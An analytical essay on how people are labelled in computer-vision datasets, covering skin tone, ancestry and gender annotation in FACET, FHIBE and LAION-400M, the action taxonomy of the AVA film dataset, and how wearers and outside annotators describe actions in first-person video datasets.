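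Three annotators judged each person's skin tone on the Monk scale, a set of ten shades designed for computer vision, and each chose at least two neighbouring shades. FACET includes how often they chose each shade, which amounts to a soft label. Gustafson and colleagues wanted several opinions because an annotator's own skin tone can affect how they see someone else's. They acknowledge that the other attributes are subjective too, but for those they relied on varied example pictures instead of more annotators. Lighting makes skin tone hard to judge even with three opinions, and 37% of people have at least some "unknown" answers.

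Gustafson and colleagues left race out of FACET, arguing that it is not reliably visible and that wrong guesses can cause distress. FACET therefore cannot show whether a model fails for people of a particular ethnicity, and the team warns users not to treat skin tone as a substitute.

### Asking the people in the pictures

FHIBE contains 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people, taken in 81 countries and territories. The participants consented to the use of their pictures, were paid and can withdraw without returning the money. They reported their age, pronouns, ancestry, skin tone and hair, as well as what they were doing in each picture. They could select more than one ancestry and write their own answer if the options did not fit, although the public release shows these answers only as "Not Listed".

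Participants still chose mainly from a list someone else wrote. For FHIBE, Xiang and colleagues asked for pronouns instead of gender identity because people share their pronouns more readily. They asked for ancestry because racial categories differ between countries. But the ancestry list is organized by geography and has no entry for an ethnic group whose members live across several regions.

According to *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), annotators rather than participants supplied the labels for head pose, distance from the camera, the box around the face, the outlines of body parts and clothes, and the positions of joints and facial features. The 296 annotators and 184 quality checkers could not overrule a participant on age, pronouns or ancestry. Checkers who disagreed with a participant about visible traits, such as apparent hair type or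 skin tone, could add their own answer, and the released dataset includes both answers.

FHIBE also links each annotation to an anonymous annotator, along with that person's age, pronouns and ancestry if they agreed to share them, so researchers can check whether different groups of annotators gave different answers. Sony asked its suppliers for annotators of varied ages, pronouns and ancestries, but relaxed this to a "best effort" when some suppliers could not meet it (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet*).

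The rules on consent and eligibility also limit who can appear. Participants had to be adults and pass a short English test. They could not live in mainland China, in countries under US sanctions, or in California, Illinois, Texas or Washington. The team used an image generator to paint over people in the background who had not consented.

Nobody can confirm self-reported ancestry or pronouns from a photograph, and some contributors appear to have submitted pictures of strangers. The team removed 3,848 suspicious pictures from 1,718 supposed participants. Reviewers then searched online for a random sample of 400 remaining participants and found 14, so Xiang and colleagues estimate that about 3.5% of the participants were suspicious at that stage. Suppliers paid more for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, which may have encouraged fraud. If someone submits a stranger's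 picture, the "self-reported" labels are the submitter's guesses about the stranger, and the submitter has a financial reason to guess a particular way.

The method is expensive. Sony paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 pictures and published about a third of them. It spent around $450,000 more on checking, legal work and the data platform. The total comes to roughly $74 per published picture, not counting the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project.

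### Results from FHIBE

Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test existing models on eight narrow tasks, such as finding faces and outlining bodies. The groups for which models worked best more often included people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry. The groups with the worst results more often included people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry.

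This pattern did not hold for every model. One face detector, RetinaFace, did worst on men of African ancestry with fairly light skin, while another, MTCNN, did best on women of African ancestry with the same skin type. "Men" and "women" here mean people who reported he/him and she/her pronouns. Gaps were much larger between groups defined by both skin tone and ancestry than between groups defined by only one, which supports the warning against using skin tone as a substitute for ancestry.

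The detailed labels helped explain some of the gaps. Face detectors were more accurate for women than for men, and for RetinaFace one reason was that bald heads are harder to detect. Models that check whether two pictures show the same person were less accurate for women, which Xiang and colleagues trace to women's more varied hairstyles. Making these models less sensitive to changes of hairstyle might help more than collecting more pictures of women.

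Self-reported labels were most useful in a test of CLIP, a general model that matches pictures with text. When CLIP could choose between gendered and neutral descriptions, it gave the neutral ones an average probability of 0.69 for pictures of men and 0.38 for pictures of women. It often got the gender wrong for people with hairstyles untypical of their gender, such as men with long hair. Onlookers also use hair as a cue, so some of these errors might have counted as correct if onlookers had labelled the pictures.

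BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, was about five times as likely to get the pronouns wrong for women as for men. When asked about a person's occupation, it sometimes gave ordinary answers such as "teacher", but for some groups it produced "drug dealer", "thief" or "prostitute".

Using FACET, Gustafson and colleagues found that a standard person detector did slightly better for lighter skin, with an average recall of 75.5% for the lightest shade and 72.6% for the darkest. Xiang and colleagues found the opposite with FHIBE, where detectors did better for darker skin. They attribute much of the conflict to how much of the body is visible. Among FHIBE pictures that showed most of the body, accuracy did not differ significantly by skin tone.

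That explanation is plausible but incomplete. A smaller set of pictures makes any difference harder to detect, and the two datasets also differ in their photographs, their skin-tone scales and who assigned the tones. FHIBE uses a six-type scale that dermatologists devised to predict sunburn. Gustafson and colleagues had rejected that scale because it distinguishes poorly between darker tones. The conflicting results therefore do not show whether self-reported labels or onlookers' labels give the fairer test.

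### Four datasets with the same four races

Unlike FACET, many face datasets label race. Khan and Fu asked whether these labels mean the same thing across datasets. They chose four datasets (FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW) that sort faces into Black, White, Asian and South Asian, sometimes under slightly different names. They trained one classifier on each, reasoning that it would learn that dataset's way of assigning race, and compared the four classifiers' predictions for the same faces.

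The classifiers were less accurate outside their own dataset. The one trained on BFW matched 90.3% of the labels on new pictures from BFW but averaged 72.2% on the other three datasets. The accuracy of the one trained on FairFace fell less, from 85.7% to 81.0%. BFW contains pictures of only 800 people, so its classifier may have been trained on too few kinds of face.

To measure agreement between the classifiers, Khan and Fu used Fleiss' kappa:

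κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P is the observed rate of agreement and P_e is the rate expected by chance, so κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Averaged over the four datasets, κ was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White. The lowest score in any one dataset was 0.44, for White faces in FairFace.

Khan and Fu suspect that higher agreement partly reflects stereotypes rather than better labels. If every dataset includes only a narrow range of Black faces, classifiers trained on those datasets will easily agree about similar faces. To test this, Khan and Fu collected pictures of two ethnic groups from each broad region and measured the classifiers' agreement again.

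| Racial category suggested by geography | Group with higher agreement | Group with lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
| White | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |
| Asian | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |
| South Asian | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |

Agreement varied far more within each racial category than between the category averages. A fairness test that reports one accuracy figure for "Asian" faces could therefore hide a failure on Filipino faces behind good results on Korean ones. Khan and Fu chose only 27 to 49 pictures by hand for each ethnic group, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the gaps are large.

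Khan and Fu also tested whether the classifiers disagreed because the datasets applied different rules or because they contained different faces. They split each dataset into three parts and trained a classifier on each. For every dataset except LAOFIW, the three classifiers generally agreed with each other more than the original four did, although each had learned from only a third as many pictures. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets follow conflicting rules. The evidence is suggestive, but the three parts of a dataset share a source of photographs as well as a way of labelling, and either could make the classifiers agree.

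### Clients, managers and annotators

Differences between datasets could come from the people who commission the labels or from the people who assign them. Two field studies emphasize different groups. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, who described the vehicle-sorting project in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, spent several weeks at that Argentine company and at another in Bulgaria. They found that clients' categories and managers' rulings outweighed annotators' views, and that annotators generally treated the categories as given.

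In 2025, Morgan Scheuerman, Allison Woodruff and Jed Brubaker reported that data workers' positions shape identity labels. They use "position" to mean a person's place in society and the experience that comes with it, which affects what the person notices in someone else and which words seem to fit. Researchers can look for such effects in FHIBE, which Scheuerman also worked on, because it includes a published record of annotators' backgrounds.

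The two findings are largely compatible, because annotators who have no say over the list of categories still have to interpret it. MIAP's annotators could not add an androgynous category, but they decided who looked "predominantly feminine". An annotator's background probably matters most where the guidelines leave such decisions open. Training can leave fewer of them open, as it did for FACET, where annotators had to match the researchers' answers to be accepted. It may also hide the annotators' influence, since people who would have read the pictures differently either learn the expected answer or leave the project.

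FHIBE offers a little evidence on the role of employers. When three sets of workers at the same supplier labelled the same 70 pictures, their answers about visible attributes agreed more than 80% of the time. Agreement between suppliers was about 70%. A supplier's training and rulings could explain the difference, though suppliers also recruit different people.

Other research suggests that annotators' backgrounds matter too. Khan and Fu cite studies in which people's own racial identity affected how they classified others, and in which observers agreed less about the faces of people who were neither White nor Black. This research doesn't establish which influence is stronger overall. It is compatible with Miceli, Schuessler and Yang's evidence, which is about who has authority at two companies and doesn't show that annotators' views hardly matter, since someone without authority can still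 affect thousands of small decisions.

### From captions to model bias

Labels on people also let researchers examine how a model picks up associations between gender and, say, occupations. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled people for this purpose in a collection of 400 million captioned web pictures, which developers have used to train models that connect images and text. About 376 million of the pictures were still online when the team collected them. Human annotators could not label that many people, so the team used machine labellers.

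A detector first drew boxes around people. The team discarded boxes too small to judge, which left about 200 million in 108 million pictures. Three existing vision-language models labelled a sample of 3 million boxes as "female", "male", "mixed" (several people of different genders) or "unclear". The team trained a classifier on 100,000 of these, mostly ones on which all three models agreed, and used it to label the whole collection.

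All the gender labels are therefore machine-inferred, and the only genders available for one person are male and female. Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge both limits and restrict access to the labels. The classifier matched 97.2% of its test labels, but those came from the same three models, so the figure mostly measures how well it reproduces those models' labels. A more informative check compared the classifier with two human annotators on 648 boxes. The classifier never labelled someone male whom the humans had labelled female, or the reverse. But it sometimes assigned a gender from clothing when most of the body was hidden and the humans had answered "unclear".

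Race was harder to label. The team used seven categories and found training examples by searching captions for related countries and terms, then keeping the people on whom the three models agreed. Like ImageNet's searches, this method favours people who look the way others would expect from the caption. Cohen's kappa, a version of the same measure for two raters, was 0.64 between the classifier and the human annotators, and 0.65 between the two humans.

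Men made up about 42% of the boxes and women 35%. Men appeared with captions containing crime-related words 57% more often than expected from their overall share. The excess was 206% for people labelled Middle Eastern and 51% for those labelled Black.

To measure transfer to models, the team compared two numbers for each of 2,261 words for social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner". For the first number, the team took all pictures in the training data that had the word in their captions and showed only men or only women, then calculated the share that showed women.

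The second number describes the trained model. CLIP represents each word and picture as a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity between two lists measures how closely CLIP associates them. For a word c, a set F of pictures of women and a set M of pictures of men, the bias is

d(c) = [mean similarity of c to F − mean similarity of c to M] / standard deviation of the similarities of c to all the pictures.

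A positive d(c) means that CLIP associates the word more with women, and a negative one more with men. The team fitted a straight line to predict d(c) from the share of women in the training pictures. The fit explained 57% and 64% of the variation between words when F and M came from two outside collections, and 71% when they came from LAION-400M itself.

For Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text, the team produced at least 100 pictures per word and calculated the share of women among those that showed a single person of recognisable gender. The line explained 63 to 64% of the variation for the two versions tested. Both versions were trained on parts of a larger related collection, so the team had to assume that the associations in that collection were similar.

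These results are the basis for the finding that 60 to 70% of the measured gender bias is linearly predictable from how often concepts and genders occur together in the training data. The percentage describes how well the data predict which words lean towards men or women, and by how much relative to other words. It does not mean that the data cause 60 to 70% of the bias and the model causes the rest. If training doubled every imbalance, a linear fit would explain 100% of the variation even though the model had made every bias worse. Some of the unexplained variation may be measurement error, including mistakes in the gender labels.

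The fit could look better than it is because one of the three models used to label the training data also labelled the gender of people in Stable Diffusion's pictures. If that model tends to label anyone with long hair as a woman, the same mistake affects both sets of labels. This is less of a concern for CLIP, where the relationship also held with outside pictures. Training new models on altered captions or pictures would be the most direct test of whether those changes affect the bias, but the team did not do this. The analysis of race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people the classifier had labelled as non-white.

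## The eighty actions of the AVA film dataset

AVA (Atomic Visual Actions) is a Google dataset of film clips labeled with what each person is doing and, very often, what they are watching or listening to. To build it, Gu, Sun and colleagues (2017, *AVA*) took 15 minutes from each of 430 films and had annotators label everyone in them once per second. This produced about 1.58 million labels from a list of 80 actions.

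### One frame, step by step

In an invented frame from a burial scene, a man kneels at the grave with his cap in his hands, a woman rests her hand on his shoulder, and a priest, half hidden by a headstone, reads aloud from a book.

Software drew the first boxes around people. The team set it to avoid false boxes, so it missed some people. Annotators then drew the missing boxes, which added 5% to the total. In the burial scene, the software might find the man and the woman but miss the priest, and an annotator would then draw his box.

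Annotators then labelled one person at a time. They saw the frame with a box around that person, next to a looping clip that ran from 1.5 seconds before the frame to 1.5 seconds after it. Three seconds are enough to tell picking something up from putting it down, but they leave out earlier context, such as a funeral procession. Annotators had to give each person one pose. They could also choose up to three interactions with objects and up to three with other people, and could tick "other action" if nothing on the list fitted.

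| Person | Pose | Objects | Other people | Missing from the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | crouch/kneel | carry/hold | listen to | mourning, praying |
| Woman | stand | none | watch | comforting |
| Priest | stand | carry/hold, read | talk to | leading a burial |

Annotation had two stages, because annotators who searched a list of 80 actions kept missing correct ones. Several annotators first proposed labels, and annotators then checked the pooled proposals. Three people annotated each clip, and a label stayed if at least two of them confirmed it. For more than half of the actions, the checking stage at least doubled the number of labels that stayed.

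Gu and colleagues take this as evidence that checking recovers labels people had overlooked. That is probably true of many labels, since 80 options are hard to keep in mind. But people also tend to accept a label they are shown, as Yang and colleagues noticed with ImageNet. A label in AVA therefore means that two people found the description acceptable, not that either would have chosen it.

Google Research's *ActivityNet challenge ground truth release* describes a later round of rating, which added another 2.5% of labels that were missing. It also specifies that each row gives a video, a time, a box, one action and a number that identifies the person from one second to the next. The rows do not include the annotators' votes, so a label that all three confirmed looks the same as one that a third annotator rejected. They also have no column for the other person in an interaction, so a user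 can learn that the man at the grave is listening to somebody but not who that person is.

### Why the list stops at small movements

The reason for choosing small physical actions comes from *Midwest and its children* (Barker and Wright, 1954), a study of children in a Kansas town. It drew on skilled observers' accounts of the children's everyday behaviour and found that people can describe the same behaviour at several levels. *An Action Is Worth Multiple Words* (Kim, Moltisanti and colleagues, 2022) retells its example of a child who is going down the stairs, walking to school and getting an education, all at once.

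At the finest level, people describe actions as body movements or the handling of objects. At coarser levels, they most naturally describe what someone is trying to do. Gu and colleagues conclude that defining a list of actions is an "ill posed" problem, because no single level of this hierarchy is correct, and that nobody could list every purposeful episode in people's lives. They argue that actions on a scale of seconds are physical and have clear visual signatures. Annotators can see, for example, whether a man is sitting.

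Working second by second also avoids disagreement about when an action begins and ends, which was common among annotators in an earlier contest on recognising actions in video. AVA's annotators only had to decide whether the action was happening in the middle frame.

The argument is a good reason to prefer "kneel" to "mourn" as a label, but an action can be short and still depend on intention, as several on the list do. Whether a man is fighting or play-fighting depends on what he means to do, as does whether someone by a river with a rod is fishing. The list also includes "play with kids", "martial art" and "take a photo", which all involve more than movement.

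### What the eighty labels cover

Gu and colleagues wanted a list of general actions that people can recognise on sight and that together cover nearly everything people do. They started from earlier datasets and revised the list until it covered about 99% of the actions that annotators labelled. This figure can hide gaps in the list, because an annotator who marks a praying man as "stand" has no need to tick "other action".

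The paper's appendix counts the labels in the training and validation films, and its counts add up as follows.

| Type of label | Actions on the list | Labels | Most frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 14 | 423,677 | stand, sit, walk |
| Interaction with an object | 49 | 163,388 | carry/hold, touch, ride |
| Interaction with a person | 17 | 487,393 | watch, talk to, listen to |

"Watch" and "listen to" make up 31% of all these labels, including the versions for television and music. Annotators marked nearly half of the boxed people as watching someone. These labels describe perception, even though the list is meant to be physical, and annotators have to infer them from where a person's head and eyes point and from who is speaking. This is probably easier in film than in life, because actors try to show the audience what their characters notice. Annotators label what the character perceives,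 even though the actor at the grave may not be listening to the priest.

Some labels cover both customary gestures and everyday movements. "Bend/bow (at the waist)" covers a bow to a host and a bend to tie a shoe. "Crouch/kneel" covers prayer, a marriage proposal and scrubbing the floor. The list has separate labels for shaking hands and waving, but none for greeting someone with a bow or the palms pressed together.

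The list also has no joint actions. Gu and colleagues treat each person as "an agent with individual choices", even when two people hug, and label each one separately. Four men carrying a coffin are labeled as four people who each walk and hold an object. "Take" and "give/serve" often occur on different people in the same frame, as do "talk to" and "listen to", so the data preserves some of the connection, but a user has to guess which people belong together.

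The team used films in place of everyday life because it had no large supply of ordinary behaviour to label. To find films, the researchers listed leading actors of many nationalities, searched YouTube for each name, and kept long colour videos tagged as film or television. They deliberately did not search for actions, because a video tagged "opening a door" probably shows an unusual door or an unusual way of opening one, much as ImageNet's search for "Bahamian" returned people in costume. This method was an improvement on choosing pictures by keyword.

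The frequencies of actions in AVA do not match real life, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that films show action with biases, including gender bias. "Smoke" has 3,528 labels and "cook" has 79. "Fight/hit (a person)" has 3,069, about twice as many as "hug". These are counts of labelled seconds, so one long fight can add hundreds of labels. The researchers left 20 rare actions out of the standard test because too few examples would make the scores unreliable, including cooking, chopping, stirring, digging, brushing teeth and playing with children. A model therefore needs to recognise martial arts to do well on AVA, but not most housework.

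### One movement, several descriptions

Barker and Wright's levels resemble a point that philosophers were making at about the same time. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who moves his arm up and down, works a pump, fills a house's water tank and poisons the people who live there. She argued that these are four descriptions of one action. The question "why?" connects them, because he moves his arm to work the pump and works the pump to fill the tank. An action can be intentional under one description but not another. If the man did not know about the poison, he would fill the tank intentionally without intentionally poisoning anyone.

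Donald Davidson gave a similar example in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). Someone flips a switch, turns on a light, illuminates a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson counted this as one action with four descriptions. Alvin Goldman disagreed in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970) and held that they are four distinct acts, linked because the person does one by doing another. The dispute changes little for annotation, because on either view several descriptions are true of the same three seconds of film.

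Davidson's later paper "Agency" (1971) offers AVA some support. He argued there that all our actions are movements of the body, which we redescribe in terms of their effects. If so, a complete list of movements would cover every action, but it would still omit most of what people want to know about actions, including whether they were intentional. AVA labels both a stumble and a deliberate dive to the ground "fall down", though on Davidson's account the stumble is not an action.

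AVA's own statistics contain traces of rival descriptions. Gu and colleagues measured which labels tend to follow one another on the same person from one second to the next. They used normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = ln [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] / (−ln p(x, y))

Here p(x) and p(y) are the frequencies of the two labels and p(x, y) is the frequency of the pair. The result is −1 for labels that never occur together, 0 for unrelated labels and 1 for labels that always occur together. The strongest pair of different labels was "ride" followed by "drive", at 0.68, and the next was "watch (e.g., TV)" followed by "work on a computer", at 0.64.

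The paper presents these pairs as common-sense sequences. Some are, such as "fall down" followed by "lie/sleep" (0.46), but hardly anyone goes from riding in a car to driving it within a second. More likely, annotators had two plausible descriptions for a person in a car, or for a person facing a screen, and either used both or switched between them.

### When annotators can choose several verbs

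Labelling studies can show whether people choose several verbs for a clip when allowed to, and whether they choose the same ones, but they cannot settle what an action is. In *Learning Visual Actions Using Multiple Verb-Only Labels*, Wray and Damen (2019) picked one clip for each kind of action from three first-person video collections that include kitchen scenes. They asked 30 to 50 online workers to select every verb that applied from a list of 90. A verb's score was the share of workers who selected it.

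One verb is not enough to describe opening a door. "Open" describes the result, "pull" the manner, and "grab", "hold" and "turn" what the hand does to the handle. The workers agreed about verbs that clearly did or did not fit a clip. They disagreed about what Wray and Damen call supplementary verbs, which describe parts of the action, such as "hold" when someone is pouring oil. Agreement was highest for "crack" and lower for vague verbs such as "move". The workers seem to have agreed about what was happening but disagreed about how much of it to mention.

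This is encouraging for anyone who wants physical labels, but it covers a narrow range of descriptions. Nearly all the verbs describe handling objects, and none resembles "making dinner for her father". Wray and Damen also did not compare workers from different countries. The study found agreement about what hands are doing, but it did not test the coarser levels of Barker and Wright's hierarchy.

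Models scored higher when trained on several verbs. On the largest of the three collections, accuracy was 59.2% with one verb per clip, 71.9% with every verb that at least half of the workers chose, and 72.9% with soft labels giving the share of workers who chose each verb. The comparison is imperfect because a model scored against a single verb gets no credit for naming another suitable one.

Agreement was lower, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, when Kim and colleagues asked annotators for several verbs on harder material. They started with a large set of narrated first-person kitchen videos and took the clips on which a model's first guess had been wrong. At least three annotators labelled each clip, choosing from the model's ten most likely verbs and the original label. The team removed unclear clips and kept 3,493, with an average of 2.4 verbs each.

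That figure shows only moderate agreement on clips of people preparing food, and it might have been lower with other annotators. The 26 who took part were similar people, mostly computer science students. The team also had clips relabelled when an annotator chose too few verbs or usually missed the original label, which may have raised agreement. But these clips were ones that had been difficult for a model, so agreement on ordinary clips could be higher.

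Kim and colleagues also tested whether a fixed list of companion verbs could solve the problem. If "take" and "remove" often apply together, a model might learn to treat one as implying the other. With companion verbs taken from similar clips, the model's first choice was acceptable for 56.0% of test clips, compared with 28.0% when all clips shared one fixed list. Under a gentler training method, which ignored the companion verbs instead of counting them as correct, the same change lowered the figure from 55.2% to 48.4%. Peeling a carrot is also cutting it and removing its skin, but removing a lid involves no peeling. The verbs that fit together depend on the particular action, as one would expect if descriptions belong to single events.

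In *BABEL*, Punnakkal, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) went further and let annotators type whatever they liked. The annotators watched videos of a moving figure, made from 43.5 hours of motion capture, which records the movements of a person's body. Workers in the US and Canada named the action in each sequence. If they saw more than one, they also had to name the whole sequence as a single action. For many sequences, other annotators then marked when each smaller action began and ended.

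The workers produced 15,472 different labels. Some were misspellings or other forms of the same word, but others described movement at different levels, from "raise left leg" to "walk" to "walk backwards stylishly". When five people labelled each of 29 sequences, they differed in which actions they named, how many they named and where they divided them. Workers also gave the same stretch of movement two descriptions at once, such as "eating food" and "raise right hand to mouth". This illustrates Anscombe's point, and the workers did it without a list of labels to prompt them.

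Free descriptions also leave things out. One worker described a sequence as picking up and placing an object, but that action took up only 20% of the time, while walking to and from the object took 40%. Punnakkal and colleagues suggest that people mention the part that changes something in the world. The description is sensible, but a model trained on that single label also learns to label the walking as "pick up".

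Most classifiers need a fixed list of categories, so Punnakkal and colleagues grouped labels with similar meanings by computer, corrected the groups by hand and arrived at 260 categories. "Stroll" and "stride" both became "walk". Like AVA's designers, the researchers chose the categories, but they did so after the annotators had labelled the data. They also published the original labels so that others can group them differently.

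### What a model trained on AVA can output

A person can sit, talk and watch at the same time, so AVA's models cannot use probabilities that add up to 1 across all eighty actions. Gu and colleagues gave each action its own yes-or-no output and summed the binary cross-entropy over all of them. Training therefore pushes the model's probability for each action towards the share of similar cases in which the annotators' vote kept the label.

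That share differs from the share of people who would accept the label. Suppose a fraction *a* of possible annotators would accept "listen to" for a silent guest, and three of them vote independently. At least two accept it with probability 3*a*² − 2*a*³, so the label is kept in about 10% of such cases when *a* is 0.2 and about 90% when *a* is 0.8. Even a perfectly trained model would therefore make minority readings look rarer than they are.

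For the burial scene, a model can output boxes with high scores for "crouch/kneel", "carry/hold" and "listen to", but not for "praying" or "mourning". Its output also cannot show that the woman is comforting the man or that the three people are taking part in one ceremony. Gu and colleagues hope that developers will combine small actions into larger events. This will work for some events, such as a meal, but kneeling, holding something and listening also fit a marriage proposal. To tell a burial from a proposal, a program would need information about the surroundings and customs that the labels do not contain. The lack of this information also matters for systems that infer what people want from the actions a classifier recognises.

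The usual score is mean average precision. For each action, the test ranks the model's detections by confidence and measures what share are correct at each point down the list. A detection counts as correct if it names a labelled action and its box overlaps the annotated box closely enough. Averaging over the 60 tested actions gives rare ones such as swimming the same weight as standing.

The first model scored 15.6% on the validation films but 76.3% on an older test with 24 actions. It scored 75.3% when it only had to locate people, so finding them was not the main difficulty. It did well on swimming, which has few examples but a distinctive setting, and poorly on touching and smoking, which have many examples.

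Scores have since roughly tripled. Rajasegaran, Pavlakos and colleagues (2023), in *On the Benefits of 3D Pose and Tracking for Human Action Recognition*, reached 45.1% by following each person through the film and estimating the body's position in three dimensions. The model in *Enhancing Video Transformers for Action Understanding with VLM-aided Training* (2024) learned partly from GPT-4's written descriptions of the training videos and reached 46.2%, compared with 39.5% without them. *JoVALE* (2024) reached 40.1% by combining pictures, sound and descriptions of the scene. These scores use the corrected labels, so the comparison with 15.6% is approximate.

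It is hard to know how much models can still improve, because Gu and colleagues call human annotators consistent but give no rate of agreement and no human score on the test. If a model predicts "listen to" and only one of three annotators confirmed it, the prediction counts as an error. The 2.5% of labels added later show that the earlier test had marked some correct answers wrong.

*SVAG-Bench* (2025) sets the harder task of finding and following everyone who is performing a described action. On one of its test sets, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which both now have successors, scored below 0.1 out of 100. The best specialised model scored only 1.6, so the low scores reflect the difficulty of the task as much as any weakness of general models.

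AVA's way of dividing up behaviour has also spread to other data. Google applied it to 238,000 short videos from another collection, labelling one frame in each. *Group Relative Augmentation for Data Efficient Action Detection* (2025) converted the MOMA dataset to AVA's format, labelling each person's actions separately in selected frames.

### How far physical labels escape culture

A defender of AVA can reply that every list leaves something out, and that small physical actions are the least culture-bound choice. Someone who knows nothing about Christian burial can see that the man is kneeling, and a model without the label "praying" can't mistakenly apply it to a man who is grieving. The kitchen studies give this argument some support, because people agreed on the main verbs for handling objects even when they disagreed about the details.

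The reply is convincing for "sit", "walk" and "hold", but weaker for the list as a whole, because the list follows English verbs. *An Analysis of Action Recognition Datasets for Language and Vision Tasks* (Gella and Keller, 2017) found that researchers had picked the labels by hand for most such datasets. It points out that English uses "ride" for both horses and bicycles, while German uses "reiten" for a horse and "fahren" for a bicycle, and Spanish also has two verbs. AVA uses "ride" for riding a horse, riding a bicycle and being a passenger in a car, and has a separate label for driving, although "fahren" also covers driving a car. A German-speaking team might well have grouped these actions differently. The example concerns words, though, and does not show that German and American annotators see different things when someone gets on a horse.

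The harm from leaving out custom also depends on how the labels are used. When "bow" and "bend" share a label, a program that counts people sitting in a waiting room is unaffected, but one meant to describe a Japanese film to a blind viewer would miss that a bow is a greeting.

The reply fails for "watch" and "listen to", two of the most frequent labels in the dataset. An annotator who expects listeners to face the speaker may reject "listen to" for a man who looks at the ground out of respect. Nobody can tell from AVA how often this happened, because Gu and colleagues do not report where the annotators lived, and the released labels do not include each annotator's votes.

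## First-person video: the wearer, the outside narrator and the machine labeller

AVA's annotators watched actors from the outside and chose from a fixed list of verbs. Egocentric video comes from a camera worn on the head, so researchers can also get labels by asking the wearer what he or she was doing.

Three projects differ in who describes the wearer's actions. EPIC-KITCHENS, a collection of kitchen recordings, had the wearers describe their own actions. Ego4D, a much larger collection by Facebook and 13 universities, used outside annotators. EgoCaptioner, a model from November 2026 that writes captions for first-person video, was trained on descriptions by two commercial AI models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and ByteDance's Seed2.1 pro.

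| | EPIC-KITCHENS | Ego4D | EgoCaptioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who describes the action | the wearer | two outside annotators per clip | Gemini and Seed |
| Unit of action | a verb and its object | one sentence for each thing that happens | a timed step within a longer event |
| Purpose | one sentence per recording about the overall goal | a short summary of the overall activity | a closing sentence on the activity and its purpose |
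| Other people | none | letters such as X and Y | descriptions of their appearance and behaviour |
| Researchers' categories | 125 classes of verb | 115 classes of verb | four types of event |

### Wearers who describe their own cooking

For *Scaling Egocentric Vision* (2018), Damen, Doughty and colleagues gave head cameras to 32 volunteers in Britain, Canada, Italy and the United States, who recorded every visit to their kitchens for three days. The volunteers then watched their recordings and described their actions aloud, because the researchers considered them best qualified to label what they had done. They could use any words, but the researchers asked for a present-tense verb with an object, such as "wash carrot". Seventeen narrated in English, and the others in Italian, Spanish, Greek or Chinese.

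Wearers know things that the camera doesn't show clearly. One narrated "tip out paneer", where an onlooker who didn't know the cheese might have written "tofu". But the 39,596 narrations average only 2.8 words, which leaves little room for reasons, so Damen and colleagues' claim that self-narration reflects "true intention" is too strong. The wearers stated a purpose mainly in the one sentence they gave about each recording's overall goal. They mentioned opening things more often than closing them, apparently because their attention had already moved to the next task. Other people do not appear, because the researchers asked everyone to film alone.

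Online workers then transcribed the commentary, translated it where necessary, and marked when each action began and ended. They could report that an action was not visible, but did so for only 32 narrations. They had read each phrase before looking for the action, which weakens the support this low number gives to the wearers' accounts. The researchers then sorted the words into 125 verb classes and 331 noun classes, with "cup" and "mug" in the same class. A model trained on these classes therefore learns the researchers' judgements about which actions count as the same, along with the wearers' accounts of what happened.

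### Describing strangers to a friend on the phone

*Ego4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2021) contains 3,670 hours of video recorded by 931 people in nine countries. The researchers consulted an American government survey of how people spend their time to decide which activities to cover. Participants chose freely what to do while wearing the camera, but the researchers recruited them with that survey in mind.

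The team cut the recordings into clips of up to five minutes and gave each clip to two annotators, who worked independently. Each annotator wrote a summary of one to three sentences, then watched again and paused to write a sentence whenever something happened. The team told annotators to imagine they were describing the video to a friend on the phone. The annotators wrote "#C" for the camera wearer and other letters for everyone else, as in "#C passes a card to #Y".

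This format can record what other people do, which EPIC-KITCHENS could not, but annotators still added guesses. Published examples call a wearer who is cutting sausages "he" and another who is studying "she", although a head camera rarely shows more of its wearer than the hands. The annotators presumably inferred gender from hands, clothes or voices, so these pronouns record perceived gender.

Ego4D's narrations mostly follow visible movement. Annotators wrote 63.6 sentences a minute for a person harvesting crops and 0.17 for a person watching television, so a viewer absorbed in a film appears to do almost nothing. AVA's annotators would have labelled the television viewer "watch" at every second.

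Ego4D is also stricter about motives than most such projects. For one task, annotators wrote questions that wearers might later ask about their own recordings, and the rules banned questions that required guessing someone's intentions. Annotators could ask what a visitor left on the porch but not why. The rule keeps unfounded guesses out of the data, but it also leaves out most of what the visitor was trying to do.

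The annotators worked at two sites in Africa, but only 14 of the wearers lived on the continent, all of them in Rwanda. Grauman and colleagues acknowledge that the narrations lean towards the annotators' local word choices. They kept both accounts of every clip, so anyone can compare them, and explained that merging was unnecessary because no benchmark treated the narrations as ground truth. The narrations still shaped the benchmarks, because the team used them to choose which videos to label further and to build its 115 verb classes, one of which covers "cut", "chop" and "slice". *HD-EPIC* (Perrett, Darkhalil and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers later generated about 12,000 test questions from the narrations.

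### What wearers add when researchers ask why

HD-EPIC returned to self-narration and collected more detail. Nine people recorded 41 hours in their own kitchens and described what they did and, where relevant, how and why. Of their 59,454 narrations, 27% include a phrase about how and 19% a phrase about why. One wearer brushed a bit of onion skin off a chopping board "because I don't want to accidentally eat it". Another shook foil wrapping to make sure it was empty. An onlooker could see both movements but might well have taken the first for tidying up.

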